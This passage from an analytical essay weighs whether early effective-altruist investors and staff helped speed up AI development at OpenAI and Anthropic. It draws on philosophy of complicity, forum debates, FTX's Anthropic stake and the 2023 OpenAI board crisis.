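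Those who object to complicity often appeal to the novelist Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn, who said in his Nobel lecture that a courageous person refuses to take part in the lie. The lie may come into the world and even rule it, but not through that person. Glover called this the Solzhenitsyn principle and rejected it. He discussed Bernard Williams's example of a traveller in a South American town where soldiers are about to shoot twenty captives. If the traveller shoots one of them, the soldiers will free the rest. Someone who refuses in order to avoid killing leaves nineteen people to die who could have been saved. Glover suspected that we admire the honesty and the horror of killing that such a refusal may show, and wrongly infer from the person's good character that the decision was right.

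How well this applies to AI investors depends on how much good would be lost if they refused to invest. Nobody would die if Tallinn didn't buy shares, but the world would lose the safety work he would have funded from the profits and whatever a careful shareholder might have achieved inside the company. Tallinn says his shares brought him less influence than he had hoped. Refusing looks self-indulgent in Glover's sense if the donations do a lot of good, but if Dai's doubts about donations are justified, refusing would sacrifice little.

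The philosopher Mark Budolfson, who criticises Glover's views on collective action, argues that people are not required to make a sacrifice they know to be futile. This principle would help the investors' case. Refusing would have been a sacrifice for Tallinn, but it would have been futile only if the replacement argument is correct and his endorsement didn't matter.

Glover's more promising answer to the weapons scientist was to look at the side effects of taking the job. The scientist could do useful research elsewhere, whereas the other applicants might not care whether their work was useful. Taking the job makes weapons research look a little more respectable to colleagues. Turning it down on principle may slightly improve the moral climate, while a candidate who is rejected will only complain about unemployment. A scientist who refuses can also campaign against the work without looking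 like a hypocrite, and avoids a long deception and self-disgust.

These points, made in 1975, are close to the ones about endorsement, silence and bias. They weigh against taking part, but other reasons can outweigh them. Glover imagined an obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospects, who might be right to take the job. He also said that a refusal by someone as famous as the philosopher Bertrand Russell would count for far more than most people's. Among people who worry about AI, Tallinn and Moskovitz are much more like Russell than like the obscure scientist.

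One refusal may also encourage others. Glover called such effects spirals, and gave the example of a small party that attracts voters because its vote is already rising. In an older online discussion of replaceability, one person recalled that during the 1980s more and more people in Hungary dared to say no to the secret police, and that the consequences became less and less serious. People who had thought themselves completely replaceable may have been wrong. The same discussion included Oskar Schindler as a case on the other side. He ran munitions factories for the Nazis below capacity and used them to save Jews, whereas someone else would have run them better and saved nobody. His example supports taking a position in a bad enterprise, but only for people who use it very differently from whoever would otherwise have held it.

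In *Complicity and Causality* (2007), the legal philosopher John Gardner returned to Solzhenitsyn's remark and concluded that a wrong can't come into the world through someone who has made no difference to it. On his account, the person who commits a wrong and the accomplice both contribute causally, but the accomplice contributes through the other person's action.

People can contribute to an outcome that would have happened without them. Somebody who lends a burglar a ladder has helped with the burglary, even if a neighbour had another ladder ready. Similarly, Tallinn's money helped pay for Anthropic's early work, even if other investors would have fully replaced it. The replacement argument therefore clears him of complicity only if complicity requires changing the outcome, rather than just contributing to it.

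Gardner also thought that people can sometimes be accomplices by failing to prevent someone else's wrong, though they are usually better placed to prevent their own wrongs. On that view, a worried millionaire who declines to invest but says nothing would be less innocent than they look, because they have done little to stop the company.

Investors can be complicit only if what they funded was wrong, and people disagree about whether building advanced AI is wrong. In the discussion of Bostrom's proposal, a commenter argued that even if the odds of a good outcome were 99 to 1, it would be deeply unethical to take the risk for people who had never agreed to it. On that view, even a careful lab does wrong, and it hardly matters how Anthropic compares with its rivals. Bostrom replied that people now alive could expect to live much longer if somebody develops advanced AI, even if the chance of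 making it safe is quite small. If he is right, investors may have helped with something that is good for most of the people it puts at risk, but that doesn't settle whether anyone should have asked those people first.

Another objection is that it may be wrong to profit from harm even without causing it. Gardner allowed that companies that take advantage of cheap infrastructure built by slave labour may be doing wrong although they didn't cause the slavery, but set this aside as a different problem. Similarly, whoever bought Anthropic shares from FTX's bankruptcy estate gave Anthropic no money but stands to gain from what it does. Tallinn's practice of spending his proceeds on AI safety is a better answer to this objection than the replacement argument, which is irrelevant to it.

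Dai objected that Bostrom's proposal would reward founders and early investors with profits for having made the world more dangerous. According to *Open Global Investment comparisons and critique*, Bostrom answered that society does not currently tax people for increasing such risks, and that it might be bad to punish them afterwards for following the incentives they had. He thought moral praise and blame were more suitable, and he was open to higher taxes if they stayed well below 100%.

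## Estimates of how much the funding and the people sped up AI

Moskovitz doubted that the OpenAI grant had sped anything up, and Tallinn thought it wrong to assume that AI would be moving much more slowly without him, but neither gave a number. Other people's estimates, all of them personal judgements, range from a week to four years. The range is wide partly because some estimates cover a single product and others cover everything the AI safety community has done.

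### Money and staff at OpenAI

In *What did AI Safety's specific funding of AGI R&D labs lead to?* (2023), Remmelt Ellen asked EA Forum users what would have happened if nobody had offered DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic this early support. Ryan Greenblatt, now chief scientist of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, replied that Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI was quite likely the best it had ever made. He said the grant had bought a board seat cheaply, and he thought the resulting influence had made OpenAI put more emphasis on alignment. The main drawback he could imagine was that the grant, by endorsing OpenAI, might have encouraged effective altruists to work there.

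Nick Laing objected that this left out the most important possible harm, acceleration. Greenblatt answered that the $30 million mattered far less than the work of OpenAI's EA-motivated staff. He guessed that these people had brought advanced AI forward by six months to three years, a larger effect than others he talked to believed, and that the money's effect was "relatively tiny". He did not explain how he arrived at the range.

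Greenblatt thus agrees with Moskovitz that the money hardly mattered, but because the sum was small, not because someone else would have paid it. He rejects the replacement argument for staff, since they can have saved six months only if the next-best applicants would have done less useful work, or the same work later. Laing was surprised that the difference could be so large.

The claim that effective altruists sped up AI is easier to believe about the researchers than about the funding, because few researchers in 2018 expected that simply enlarging language models would lead to human-level AI. If those few were mostly people who worried about AI, OpenAI could not easily have replaced them with others who also expected this.

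Laing and Greenblatt also disagreed about how much of a speed-up would be acceptable in exchange for more focus on alignment. Laing suggested that the grant could have done more harm than good even if it had contributed only 0.001% to speeding up the race. Greenblatt replied that if it had made the race 0.001% faster but OpenAI 5% more focused on alignment, that would be "an amazingly good trade". Over the 20 years that Open Philanthropy had in mind in 2017, 0.001% is less than two hours. Laing liked the argument but said that a 0.1% speed-up, or about a week, might outweigh the 5%. He was so uncertain that a decent counterargument could have reversed his view.

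The 5% is harder to interpret. If 100 of a lab's 1,000 researchers would otherwise have worked on alignment, 5% more focus could mean five extra people, or fifty if it means five percentage points. Laing doubted that either would help much inside an organisation devoted to making AI more capable.

Greenblatt admitted the real speed-up was probably "way, way more than 0.001%", and his own figures for staff suggest this too. He said the grant was not responsible for most of these people being at OpenAI. But if it was responsible for 5% of their effect, it brought AI forward by 9 to 55 days, or 0.1% to 0.8% of 20 years, which is at or above the level that worried Laing. So if Greenblatt is right about staff, the endorsement could have sped up AI much more than the money did. Laing therefore thought the estimate made the grant look worse. Greenblatt still thought it was probably good on balance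 that these people worked at OpenAI, because of their influence and their safety research.

Another participant offered some evidence that the influence had helped: OpenAI had just announced that it would use 20% of its computing power for alignment over four years. Will Aldred pointed out in November that OpenAI had promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by 2023, and that the computing power used in training was growing about 4.2-fold a year. At that rate, OpenAI would have about 311 times as much computing power after four years, and 20% of the 2023 amount would be less than 0.1% of the new total.

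### How much Anthropic hurried its rivals

A month before Ellen's thread, Karnofsky (2023), in *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction*, listed a successful but careful AI lab among four things that could reduce the danger. He argued that such a lab could avoid speeding up AI much by never releasing anything more advanced than its competitors already had. He disclosed that his wife owned a lot of equity in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

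Karnofsky agreed in the playbook that a world in which many people help AI labs seems worse than one in which almost nobody does. But he thought the second world was out of reach because most people working to advance AI don't believe in the risk or don't care about it, so their decisions don't depend on what worried people choose. This is also a reply to the argument from functional decision theory, because it implies that most of the possible replacements don't reason the way worried people do. He concluded that people should weigh the argument "I can't slow down AI that much by staying out of this" on its merits.

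A critic in the comments distrusted arguments of the form "but others would have done this bad thing anyway". They thought such arguments assume too much certainty about what would otherwise have happened and neglect indirect effects. For example, an additional serious competitor shows investors that competition is possible, which attracts further competitors.

The critic also disputed Karnofsky's view that the field was crowded. In mid-2023, they saw almost nobody but OpenAI and Anthropic offering the public such capable models, since Google had not been a serious competitor for months. They argued that without Anthropic, OpenAI could have taken its time after ChatGPT and again after GPT-4, but it now had to respond to new features such as Claude's ability to read very long documents. They guessed that over nine months, Anthropic's existence had brought advanced AI three to five months closer,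 mostly by leading OpenAI to release ChatGPT and GPT-4 earlier.

Anthropic had not finished Claude or released it to the public when ChatGPT came out, so the critic's guess holds only if OpenAI hurried because of what it had heard or suspected about Claude. The critic gave no evidence that OpenAI had heard or suspected anything.

Karnofsky mainly objected that releasing a product some months earlier does not bring transformative AI forward by the same amount. The critic thought the effect could be even larger, because early products bring in money, talent and chip orders, which all speed up later work, and because AI helps to build better AI. Karnofsky replied that those things would almost certainly have happened anyway at some point, and that moving each of them forward by three months does not obviously move the final result forward by more than three.

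He then described two simple models of how ChatGPT's release affected investment. In the first, ChatGPT created as much excitement as any product could, and money and talent then flowed into AI as fast as people could organise them, so an earlier ChatGPT would have brought everything else forward. In the second, investment depends on how capable the best public AI is. GPT-4 would have impressed investors just as much if it had been the first such product they saw, so it hardly matters when ChatGPT came out. Karnofsky guessed that the truth lay somewhere in between.

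Karnofsky also thought it right to assume that GPT-4 would have come out on the same date even if ChatGPT had come out later. GPT-4 followed ChatGPT by about three and a half months, so on that assumption ChatGPT's early release could have given investors and rivals a head start of at most that long. Research continued in those months anyway, and the leading labs already had enough money to work at nearly full speed. A later ChatGPT would also have delayed politicians' attention to AI, which is a drawback for anyone who hopes that governments will slow AI down.

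But Karnofsky conceded that he had been considerably more negative about helping a careful lab in mid-2022, when he worried about exactly the effects the critic described. That concession matters more for the early investors. By 2023, ChatGPT was out, and one more lab could add much less to the excitement. He thought the danger had kept falling since then, though he remained ambivalent.

A lab's replacement rate can change within a year. If others would have supplied 30% of a $100 million investment before ChatGPT and 90% afterwards, the investor added $70 million before and $10 million after. An extra dollar probably also sped up AI less after ChatGPT, because the labs had more money. The early investors put money into Anthropic in 2021 and 2022, when, by Karnofsky's own account, speeding up AI was still a serious worry, so his relative lack of concern in 2023 does not excuse those investments.

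### From investment to weeks

Paul Christiano helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains models on people's ratings of their answers. He later defended this work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. In the discussion, a participant who thought the work had only a small effect on AI progress tried to estimate that effect from investment.

They were willing to accept that ChatGPT had added $10 billion to total AI investment of $200 billion to $500 billion, an increase of 2% to 5%. They guessed that this might bring human-level AI forward by one or two weeks, or by less than a week if the increase lasted only a year. Allowing for ChatGPT's other effects, they estimated that not releasing it would have slowed AI by one to four weeks, but said they hadn't thought about it much. Karnofsky's critic attributed a speedup of several months mainly to the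 release dates of ChatGPT and GPT-4, so the two sides disagree sharply about how much a famous product matters.

The same rule gives an estimate for the EA-linked payments. The OpenAI grant, Anthropic's whole Series A and FTX's investment come to about $650 million, including money from outsiders such as Schmidt. That is 0.13% to 0.33% of the same total. If 2% to 5% speeds up AI by one or two weeks, $650 million speeds it up by between about nine hours and one day, even if nobody would have replaced any of the money.

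This calculation counts every dollar of AI investment equally, whether it went to a leading lab or to a company selling a specialized chatbot. Anthropic's first investors helped start a lab that later competed with OpenAI, at a time when few others would fund it, so each of their dollars may have sped up AI as much as hundreds of ordinary ones. The funding could have sped up AI by months only if something like that is true.

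### Ideas, recruits and the founding of labs

By 2026 the argument had moved from payments to the movement as a whole. In *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI*, the blogger henryaj argued that effective altruists had supplied two things the industry needed, RLHF and early work on scaling laws. RLHF turned models that only continue a text into useful assistants. The work on scaling laws let developers predict the results of training, which made it less risky to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on it. Some of the same people then founded Anthropic. The blogger compared them unfavourably with the physicist Leo Szilard, who at first kept quiet about the nuclear chain reaction. But the blogger admitted that all this might have happened anyway.

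Richard Ngo's *What just happened?* (2026) gave a much more detailed history. Ngo had worked on safety at DeepMind before joining OpenAI in 2021. According to Ngo, Amodei justified scaling up GPT-3 partly by arguing that safety researchers needed stronger models to study. OpenAI researchers with similar motives worked on WebGPT, which answered questions by browsing the internet. Its direct successor was ChatGPT, which one member of the team described to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web".

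Ngo's account of DeepMind bears most directly on the replacement argument. DeepMind's leaders were interested in agents that learn in virtual worlds and paid little attention to OpenAI's first language models. According to Ngo, who draws on a book by the journalist Sebastian Mallaby, that changed when the safety researcher Geoffrey Irving arrived from OpenAI and told colleagues that they were falling behind. In 2020 Irving helped start DeepMind's first large language model.

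Ngo suspected that the ChatGPT team had justified the launch by saying that somebody else would do it if they didn't. But the most likely replacements were at DeepMind and Anthropic, where people who also worried about AI were telling themselves the same thing. These researchers resembled the ten investors who each expect the others to pay. Their concern about AI also weakens Karnofsky's claim that the likely replacements were people who didn't care about the risk. His claim may be true of the industry at large but not of the few people who were building large language models in 2020.

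A participant in the discussion of Christiano's article made a good case for the other side. They were "pretty skeptical that no one else would do RLHF" and thought that John Schulman, the OpenAI researcher whose team built ChatGPT, would obviously have used it or found something as good. Ngo answered that Schulman had also been sympathetic to safety and had presented WebGPT as alignment work, so this replacement would have come from much the same circle.

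Ngo also thought that Christiano had underrated RLHF. He cited OpenAI's finding that its human raters preferred the answers of a small model trained with RLHF to those of a model more than 100 times larger trained without it. After another researcher suggested that the small model had learned to please those particular raters, Ngo conceded that the true advantage might be much smaller. The experiment is evidence of how useful RLHF was, but it can't be used to estimate how much later others would have developed it.

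Others pointed out that Google Brain, Facebook, Nvidia and many universities were working on AI regardless. One commenter on Ngo's history argued that companies unconnected with the safety community had been building larger models since about 2012, and that the field mainly needed to keep doing so. They thought the community had sped up AI by two to four years at most. Ngo also thought others would eventually have built large language models. Because computing power keeps getting cheaper, he rejected Karen Hao's claim that the models could only have come from OpenAI. The disagreement was therefore about how much later they would have appeared.

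Only part of Ngo's history is first-hand, and it contained at least one mistake. Ngo accused Amodei of being unwilling to hold back even the scaling laws paper, but withdrew the charge after a reader pointed out that OpenAI had held the paper back for about six months.

| Who gave the estimate | What sped AI up | By how much | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt, July 2023 | EA-motivated staff at OpenAI | 6 months to 3 years | Guess, no calculation given |
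| Karnofsky's critic, 2023 | Anthropic's existence | 3 to 5 months | Guess, mainly from release dates |
| Participant in the RLHF discussion | The release of ChatGPT | 1 to 4 weeks | Guess, partly from its effect on investment |
| Commenter on Ngo, August 2026 | The whole AI safety community | At most 24 to 48 months | Others were already building larger models |

To estimate the funding's effect, a critic has to multiply these figures by the share of the speedup that depended on the money. If there was a 20% chance that Anthropic would never have become a serious competitor without its early EA-linked investors, three to five months become roughly two and a half weeks to a month, on average. The effect is smaller still if Karnofsky is right that an earlier product does not mean equally early transformative AI. If Tallinn is right about venture capitalists, the funding had no effect, however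 much Anthropic sped up AI.

It is also uncertain how much blame or credit the movement deserves for its recruits. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026), by a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, reports a 2023 survey of 329 people, including some AI lab employees, who worked on global catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. When asked for their four main career influences, 60% named a programme or organisation that the grantmaker's team was funding. Respondents named university groups most often (25%), followed by 80,000 Hours (20%). The article also describes a researcher who had been fairly sure of going into finance and later worked at Anthropic and DeepMind.

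These answers suggest that many such people would not otherwise have been available to the labs. But the funder surveyed people about its own grantees, and it had found some of those people through organisations of the kind it was assessing. The survey also can't show whom the labs would have hired instead, which Greenblatt's estimate depends on.

### Whether the lost time mattered

Even a reliable figure in months would not settle how much harm the acceleration did. Some people make the overhang argument, which says that faster progress early on makes the later, more dangerous stage slower. If researchers hold back while chips get cheaper and more plentiful, somebody can later catch up suddenly. Suppose nearly dangerous AI arrives in 2028 and takes two years to become dangerous, whereas with a later start it would have arrived in 2031 and taken six months. The early start brings the danger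 forward by a year and a half, but it gives people two years, instead of six months, to study nearly dangerous systems.

Ngo replied that people had used this argument to defend speeding up algorithms, investment and public interest in turn, each time assuming that something else would limit progress later. If they speed up everything, nothing will be left to limit progress. A defender of the argument answered that the shortage of chips would still limit progress, because an AI built earlier would have fewer chips available for improving itself. Another participant thought that rapid self-improvement would probably coincide with the steepest growth in spending on chips, which would make the earlier acceleration very badly timed.

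Participants also disagreed about what to weigh against any speedup. A commenter on the capacity-building article argued that if the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic counts as a result of the movement's recruiting and community-building, the overall result has probably been strongly negative. The grantmaker answered that anyone who counts the labs must also count the wider effort to prevent catastrophes, and that without both, the world would have gained little useful time and would be facing the same risks more blindly. This demand for consistency is fair, and it applies to funders too. A funder who takes credit for the safety researchers a grant attracted can't say that it had no effect on the engineers.

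A staff member of MATS, which trains AI safety researchers, thought that a programme would do as much good as harm if it produced one typical safety researcher for every 100 people who worked on making AI more capable. They also considered one for every ten a reasonable view. MATS's own former participants go into safety jobs eight times as often as into capabilities jobs, so MATS looks excellent by either ratio. However, both ratios are for typical researchers, and most of the acceleration that critics complain about came from a few atypical people, such as Amodei.

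Sam Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, accepted many of Ngo's examples of acceleration but wanted a more careful account of the benefits. Marks thought that present AI systems could do far more damage than they do, and that alignment research was part of the reason they don't. Ngo did not attempt a fuller account of the benefits or claim to be confident that the acceleration had been bad for the world. Ngo thought neither side could reliably compare whole alternative histories.

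Ngo proposed instead that people treat arguments from very uncertain counterfactuals as rationalisation by default, unless the person making them has shown integrity, for instance by criticising an employer. Another participant saw no good alternative to reasoning about such counterfactuals, and feared that the rule would also exclude useful work. The rule would count equally against the argument that "somebody else would have paid" and an estimate that Anthropic sped up AI by three to five months, since that estimate also requires imagining a world without Anthropic.

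## What the FTX collapse and the OpenAI board crisis were taken to show

Two events after the payments of 2017 and 2022 looked like partial tests of the replacement argument. In November 2022 FTX, which had supplied most of Anthropic's money up to then, went bankrupt. A year later OpenAI's board, two of whose members had ties to effective altruism, fired Sam Altman and took him back within five days.

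FTX's collapse came too late to be a good test of the replacement argument. If FTX had failed in March 2022, just before Anthropic's Series B, its collapse would have shown whether another investor would take its place. But it failed more than six months after Anthropic announced the round, when Anthropic already had the money.

### FTX's part in the Series B

Anthropic announced the $580 million round on 29 April 2022, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI research company Anthropic raises $580M in funding* (2022). FTX's $500 million was about 86% of that round and 71% of everything Anthropic had raised in its two rounds. It was also four times the size of the Series A.

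The other investors Anthropic named were Caroline Ellison, Nishad Singh, Jim McClave, Tallinn and the Center for Emerging Risk Research. Ellison ran Alameda, Bankman-Fried's trading firm, and Singh was a senior engineer at FTX. The list includes no venture capital firm and no large technology company. Eric Schmidt, the most prominent outsider in the Series A, is not on it either.

The list of investors doesn't show whether others would have replaced Bankman-Fried. The investors whom the replacement argument assumes were waiting are absent from it, which seems to count against the argument. But his $500 million may have left no room for them, and Anthropic may have stopped looking once it had his money. Midha's account of 21 refusals suggests that demand was weak, though it is unclear how many of them came in this round.

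Tallinn has pointed out that FTX bought its Anthropic shares "after the company was well on its way". FTX therefore did not bring Anthropic into existence, but its money may still have affected how fast the company could grow, since training large models takes far more money than starting a company of 40 people.

### Why FTX bought

Bankman-Fried does not seem to have explained the purchase publicly at the time. Amodei later described him as an AI enthusiast who cared about safety, but Amodei was the seller and was recalling this after Bankman-Fried's conviction.

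Singh's testimony at the fraud trial in October 2023 adds a little evidence that at least one person at FTX wanted to help Anthropic as well as make money from it. He took part in assessing Anthropic before FTX invested, and he wanted to make a separate investment or donation himself, according to crypto.news' *FTX founder Sam Bankman-Fried’s trial day 10*. He apparently regarded a share purchase and a donation as alternatives, which a venture capitalist would not normally do.

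Singh also said that Bankman-Fried spent company funds on his own authority, and gave the Anthropic purchase as an example of an unapproved investment, ForkLog reported. He said he had complained about the excess. Singh was testifying against his former boss, so he had reason to attribute the decisions to Bankman-Fried alone, and his own part in assessing Anthropic casts some doubt on that account.

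If Singh's account is roughly right, FTX would have been hard to replace. It had $500 million available, some sympathy with Anthropic's aims, and a chief executive who could commit the money without having to persuade anyone else. Razavi needed two long memos to persuade Spark Capital to invest $75 million a year later, when ChatGPT was already famous. Other investors might together have supplied as much as FTX did, but probably not in a single cheque or as quickly.

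### The resale of the shares

After FTX collapsed in November 2022, effective altruists discussed online who would end up controlling Anthropic. The person who started the discussion suspected that FTX might hold most of the votes. Others replied that this was extremely unlikely, because a reported valuation of $4 billion implied that all the investors in the round together held about 14% of the company, and their shares might carry no votes. Someone also asked whether Anthropic might have to return the money. These worries were sensible at the time, but they were about Anthropic's future rather than what it would have done without FTX.

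One participant predicted that the bankruptcy estate would find it very hard to recover close to the full price. Another thought that if the shares were worth less than FTX had paid, the estate might try to undo the purchase by arguing that FTX was insolvent at the time and had overpaid for ideological rather than business reasons. A court that accepted this argument would have come close to finding that no ordinary investor would have paid as much.

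The prediction of a poor recovery was badly wrong. According to Fortune, the estate received $884 million for Anthropic shares, 77% more than FTX had paid. That profit does not by itself show that Anthropic was an obviously good investment, or that others would have made it if FTX had not.

The resale does not support that conclusion. The buyers paid FTX's creditors, so Anthropic received none of the money. They also bought in 2024, when they could look at products, customers and later funding that Anthropic did not have in April 2022. A high price is therefore evidence of demand for Anthropic shares in 2024, not in 2022. A low price would not have refuted the replacement argument either, because several investors can compete to buy something that later loses its value.

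Bankman-Fried's lawyers drew a similar inference at his trial. According to Blockworks' *SBF defense petitions court to let them bring up Anthropic investment*, they wanted to tell the jury that the Anthropic stake had risen substantially, as evidence that Alameda's investment strategy was sound. Prosecutors called the investment immaterial (Quiroz-Gutierrez 2023, *Prosecutors don’t want Bankman-Fried’s lawyers mentioning his $500 million investment*). Its success is also nearly immaterial to the replacement argument, because a good result shows that the buyer was lucky or shrewd but doesn't identify anyone else who would have bought the stake.

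### What Google's money shows

Google's investment of about $300 million is better evidence, because that money did go to Anthropic and came less than a year after FTX's. Google announced the partnership in early February 2023, but Cryptonewz's *Google Invests in AI Company Anthropic Despite Ties to FTX Co-Founder*, citing the Financial Times, says Google had invested in late 2022.

Google agreed to the deal in "late 2022", which could mean before or after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November. If Google agreed before the release, at least one very rich company was ready to back Anthropic without having seen the public's reaction to a chatbot. If it agreed afterwards, it may have been responding to ChatGPT, so its decision is weaker evidence of what investors would have done in April.

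Microsoft's funding of OpenAI is further evidence that technology companies were spending on AI labs before ChatGPT. *Google is investing $300M in an OpenAI challenger* (Mollman, 2023) reports that Microsoft quietly added $2 billion to its OpenAI investment in 2021, four times what FTX paid for its stake in Anthropic. However, Microsoft was supporting a partner it had chosen in 2019, and it had little reason to fund Anthropic, that partner's new rival. Google had two large AI labs of its own, and a company in that position may well prefer to wait until a start-up has something to show.

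Reports conflict on whether Google's deal valued Anthropic higher or lower than FTX's investment had. The Financial Times reported that Google paid $300 million for a stake of roughly 10%, which implies a valuation of about $3 billion. The New York Times reported a valuation of about $5 billion. According to Big Technology, FTX had paid $500 million for 13.56%, which implies about $3.7 billion.

If the lower figure for Google is right, FTX paid nearly a quarter more per share than Google did months later, even though Anthropic had made progress with Claude in the meantime. That would make Bankman-Fried look unusually generous. But technology shares fell heavily during 2022, and Google was also supplying the cloud computing that Anthropic needed, so Anthropic may have had other reasons to accept a lower price. If the $5 billion figure is right, the price FTX paid shows no sign of generosity.

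Google invested its $300 million in Anthropic after FTX had already invested, so Google's investment does not by itself show that FTX's money would have been replaced, as people who cite it suggest. Without FTX, Google would have had to invest earlier or invest more to replace that money. If it would have done neither, Anthropic would have raised about $504 million by February 2023 instead of just over $1 billion.

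A better reply for defenders of the replacement argument is that Anthropic may not have spent much of FTX's money before other investors became eager to invest. Anthropic's monthly spending in 2022 is not public, so the following figures are invented. Suppose it had $60 million left from the Series A in May 2022 and was spending $20 million a month. With the other investors' $80 million but nothing from FTX, it would have had $140 million, enough to last until about the end of November. With FTX's money as well, it would still have had $460 million left when Google announced its partnership the following February.

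On these figures, FTX's money covered a gap of a couple of months at most, and the rest was a reserve that Google, Spark or Amazon could have supplied later. That would make FTX hard to replace in April 2022 but fairly easy to replace by mid-2023. But a company with $640 million signs larger contracts for computing power than one with $140 million, and it hires people who would not join a lab with only seven months of funding. Without FTX, Anthropic might never have been spending $20 million a month, and it might have had a less impressive model to show Google.

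When Amazon agreed in September 2023 to invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic, effective altruists again argued over what would have happened otherwise. In the discussion of *Amazon to invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic*, one participant thought that the rival labs x.AI and Inflection had arguably got going only because Anthropic's split from OpenAI had made the race so intense. Another thought they would have started anyway once ChatGPT came out. The second participant had been imagining that Anthropic turned down Amazon's offer, and noticed that the first was imagining a world without Anthropic.

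The same distinction matters for FTX. By late 2023, Amazon would have invested its money somewhere in AI whatever Anthropic decided. But that doesn't show whether Anthropic would have attracted $4 billion from Amazon without FTX's earlier investment.

### The Lightcone messages

FTX's collapse also changed how some effective altruists judged their movement's whole relationship with AI labs. In August 2021 Lightcone, which runs the discussion site LessWrong, had opened an office in Berkeley for people working on AI risk and related problems. Perhaps 500 to 600 people used it. Lightcone closed the office in March 2023 and published some internal messages about the decision in *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices* (Habryka and Pace, 2023).

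Oliver Habryka wrote in one message that ideas about alignment and the communities around them had "played a pretty substantial role" in founding DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. He would have felt better about a world in which none of the three existed, though he was quite uncertain. He added that the communities seemed to have had "a quite large counterfactual effect on AI timelines", meaning that advanced AI would arrive sooner because of them. That sentence is from Habryka's message, though people often attribute it to both him and Ben Pace. In his own message, Pace named FTX, OpenAI and Anthropic among the projects that took resources from the movement without being built on principles he cared about.

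Habryka held this view before FTX collapsed. In October 2022, he wrote a long list of worries for his colleagues, including that people concerned about AI risk appeared to be responsible for a very substantial share of progress towards advanced AI. He allowed that something else might explain this, such as the movement attracting intelligent people who are open to strange ideas and might have done the same work anyway. The list did not mention FTX's purchase of Anthropic shares.

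The collapse changed how far Habryka trusted people. He wrote that he was only marginally better at judging the character of Anthropic's leaders than that of FTX's. As he understood it, Anthropic planned to do a lot of capabilities research so that it would have influence when AI became dangerous, and then to be more careful than everyone else. Unless its leaders could be trusted, he argued, supporting Anthropic only added another competitor to an arms race.

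Displacement requires sound judgement of people, both to choose a more careful company and to be a more careful owner. Many effective altruists had trusted Bankman-Fried, which is a serious problem for the argument. Anthropic's founders did somewhat better, since they noticed enough red flags to deny him votes, but they still accepted his investment.

### How large is "quite large"?

Habryka gave no figure in the message, and readers asked for one. The first to ask had understood from an earlier conversation that he meant more than a decade. That reader could see how concern about alignment might have this effect. It could help start a few companies early that aim openly at human-level AI. Their example would make it respectable to spend millions of dollars on training general models, and that spending would lead to better chips and algorithms sooner.

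But the reader did not think this had brought human-level AI forward by a decade. They thought the movement had affected when serious work on it started much more than when it would finish. Video games would have driven the development of powerful graphics chips anyway. As computing got cheaper, more people would have tried training large models, until one of them persuaded investors. The field would have started later but caught up faster. Even if the movement had given the field a ten-year head start, which the reader doubted, they expected a world without the movement to reach human-level AI less than four years after ours.

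The reader also thought that people in the alternative world would probably have cared even less about safety. The movement had given up a few years and got several leading labs that at least claimed to take the problem seriously, and the reader was not sure this was a bad trade. Karnofsky had defended OpenAI in much the same way two months earlier.

Participants gave other estimates in the replies to *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices*. One put the probability of a speed-up of more than ten years at only about 3%, because cheaper hardware would have led somebody to try the same things within a decade. Another, who was very angry about what had happened, estimated a speed-up of about five years on average. A third was surprised that the figure was so low, having assumed that people believed it was 10 to 40 years. This participant would not give up the whole history of LessWrong, including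 its explanation of the alignment problem, to get five years back. A fourth listed researchers who would have worked on AI without LessWrong, among them Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun, Ilya Sutskever and Demis Hassabis.

None of these people showed a calculation, and they were estimating the combined effect of the movement's ideas, recruits and money. A five-year effect from the whole movement is compatible with FTX's $500 million having had either no effect or a large one.

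The economist Tyler Cowen quoted Habryka's passage in *EA, AI, and the rationality community* on Marginal Revolution. He agreed that the movement's influence had been remarkable but was much happier about it, and he called the "Doomsters" the greatest accelerationists in practice. His agreement slightly strengthens the claim because he has no guilt about the labs, and members of a movement may overrate its importance even when they are blaming it. But Cowen was reacting to Habryka's passage and offered no separate evidence.

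The office closure was a small real-world example of replacement. One commenter understood that the organisations using the office had raised money for a new one within a few weeks, from the same pool of funders that supported Lightcone. Lightcone's withdrawal therefore did not stop their work. The replacement money came from people with similar aims, as in the case of the ten investors who each expect the others to pay. If the new office's funders had shared Habryka's doubts and acted on them, the organisations would have had to look much further for money.

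### Five days at OpenAI

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board fired Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, resigned the same day. Over the weekend Microsoft offered jobs to both, and soon to anyone else who wanted to leave OpenAI. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to accept unless the directors resigned and brought Altman back. By the night of 21 November the board had agreed to his return. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, the two directors with ties to effective altruism, lost their seats.

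The board crisis strongly supported the replacement argument. Within three days of the chief executive's firing, almost all the staff of OpenAI, the best-known AI lab, had the option of moving to a funder that could pay for all their work. If the board could not stop that work by firing him, a philanthropist could hardly have stopped it by withholding $30 million.

But that conclusion applies the conditions of 2023 to 2017. By 2023 Microsoft had announced about $13 billion of investment in OpenAI, so it stood to lose a lot if the staff scattered. The staff had a product used by many millions of people and shares they would soon be able to sell at a very high price. In 2017 OpenAI had no product, no shares and donors who were slow to pay, and nobody is known to have offered to hire its whole staff. If early donations helped OpenAI become so valuable, then Microsoft's offer, which is supposed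 to show that those donations didn't matter, was partly a result of them.

The move to Microsoft also never happened. It would have required new contracts, new offices and some way of carrying on work that OpenAI owned. Some signatories may have been putting pressure on the board without much wanting to work for Microsoft. Even a quick move could have delayed the work by months. The replacement would have been governed very differently, since a team inside Microsoft would not have answered to a non-profit board. The crisis is decent evidence that by 2023 the staff would have found funding again, but not that their work would have been run in the same way.

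### The board seat

Critics of Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI took the board crisis as evidence that the grant had not secured the influence that was its main justification. The directors used the board's greatest power when they fired the chief executive, but he was reinstated within days.

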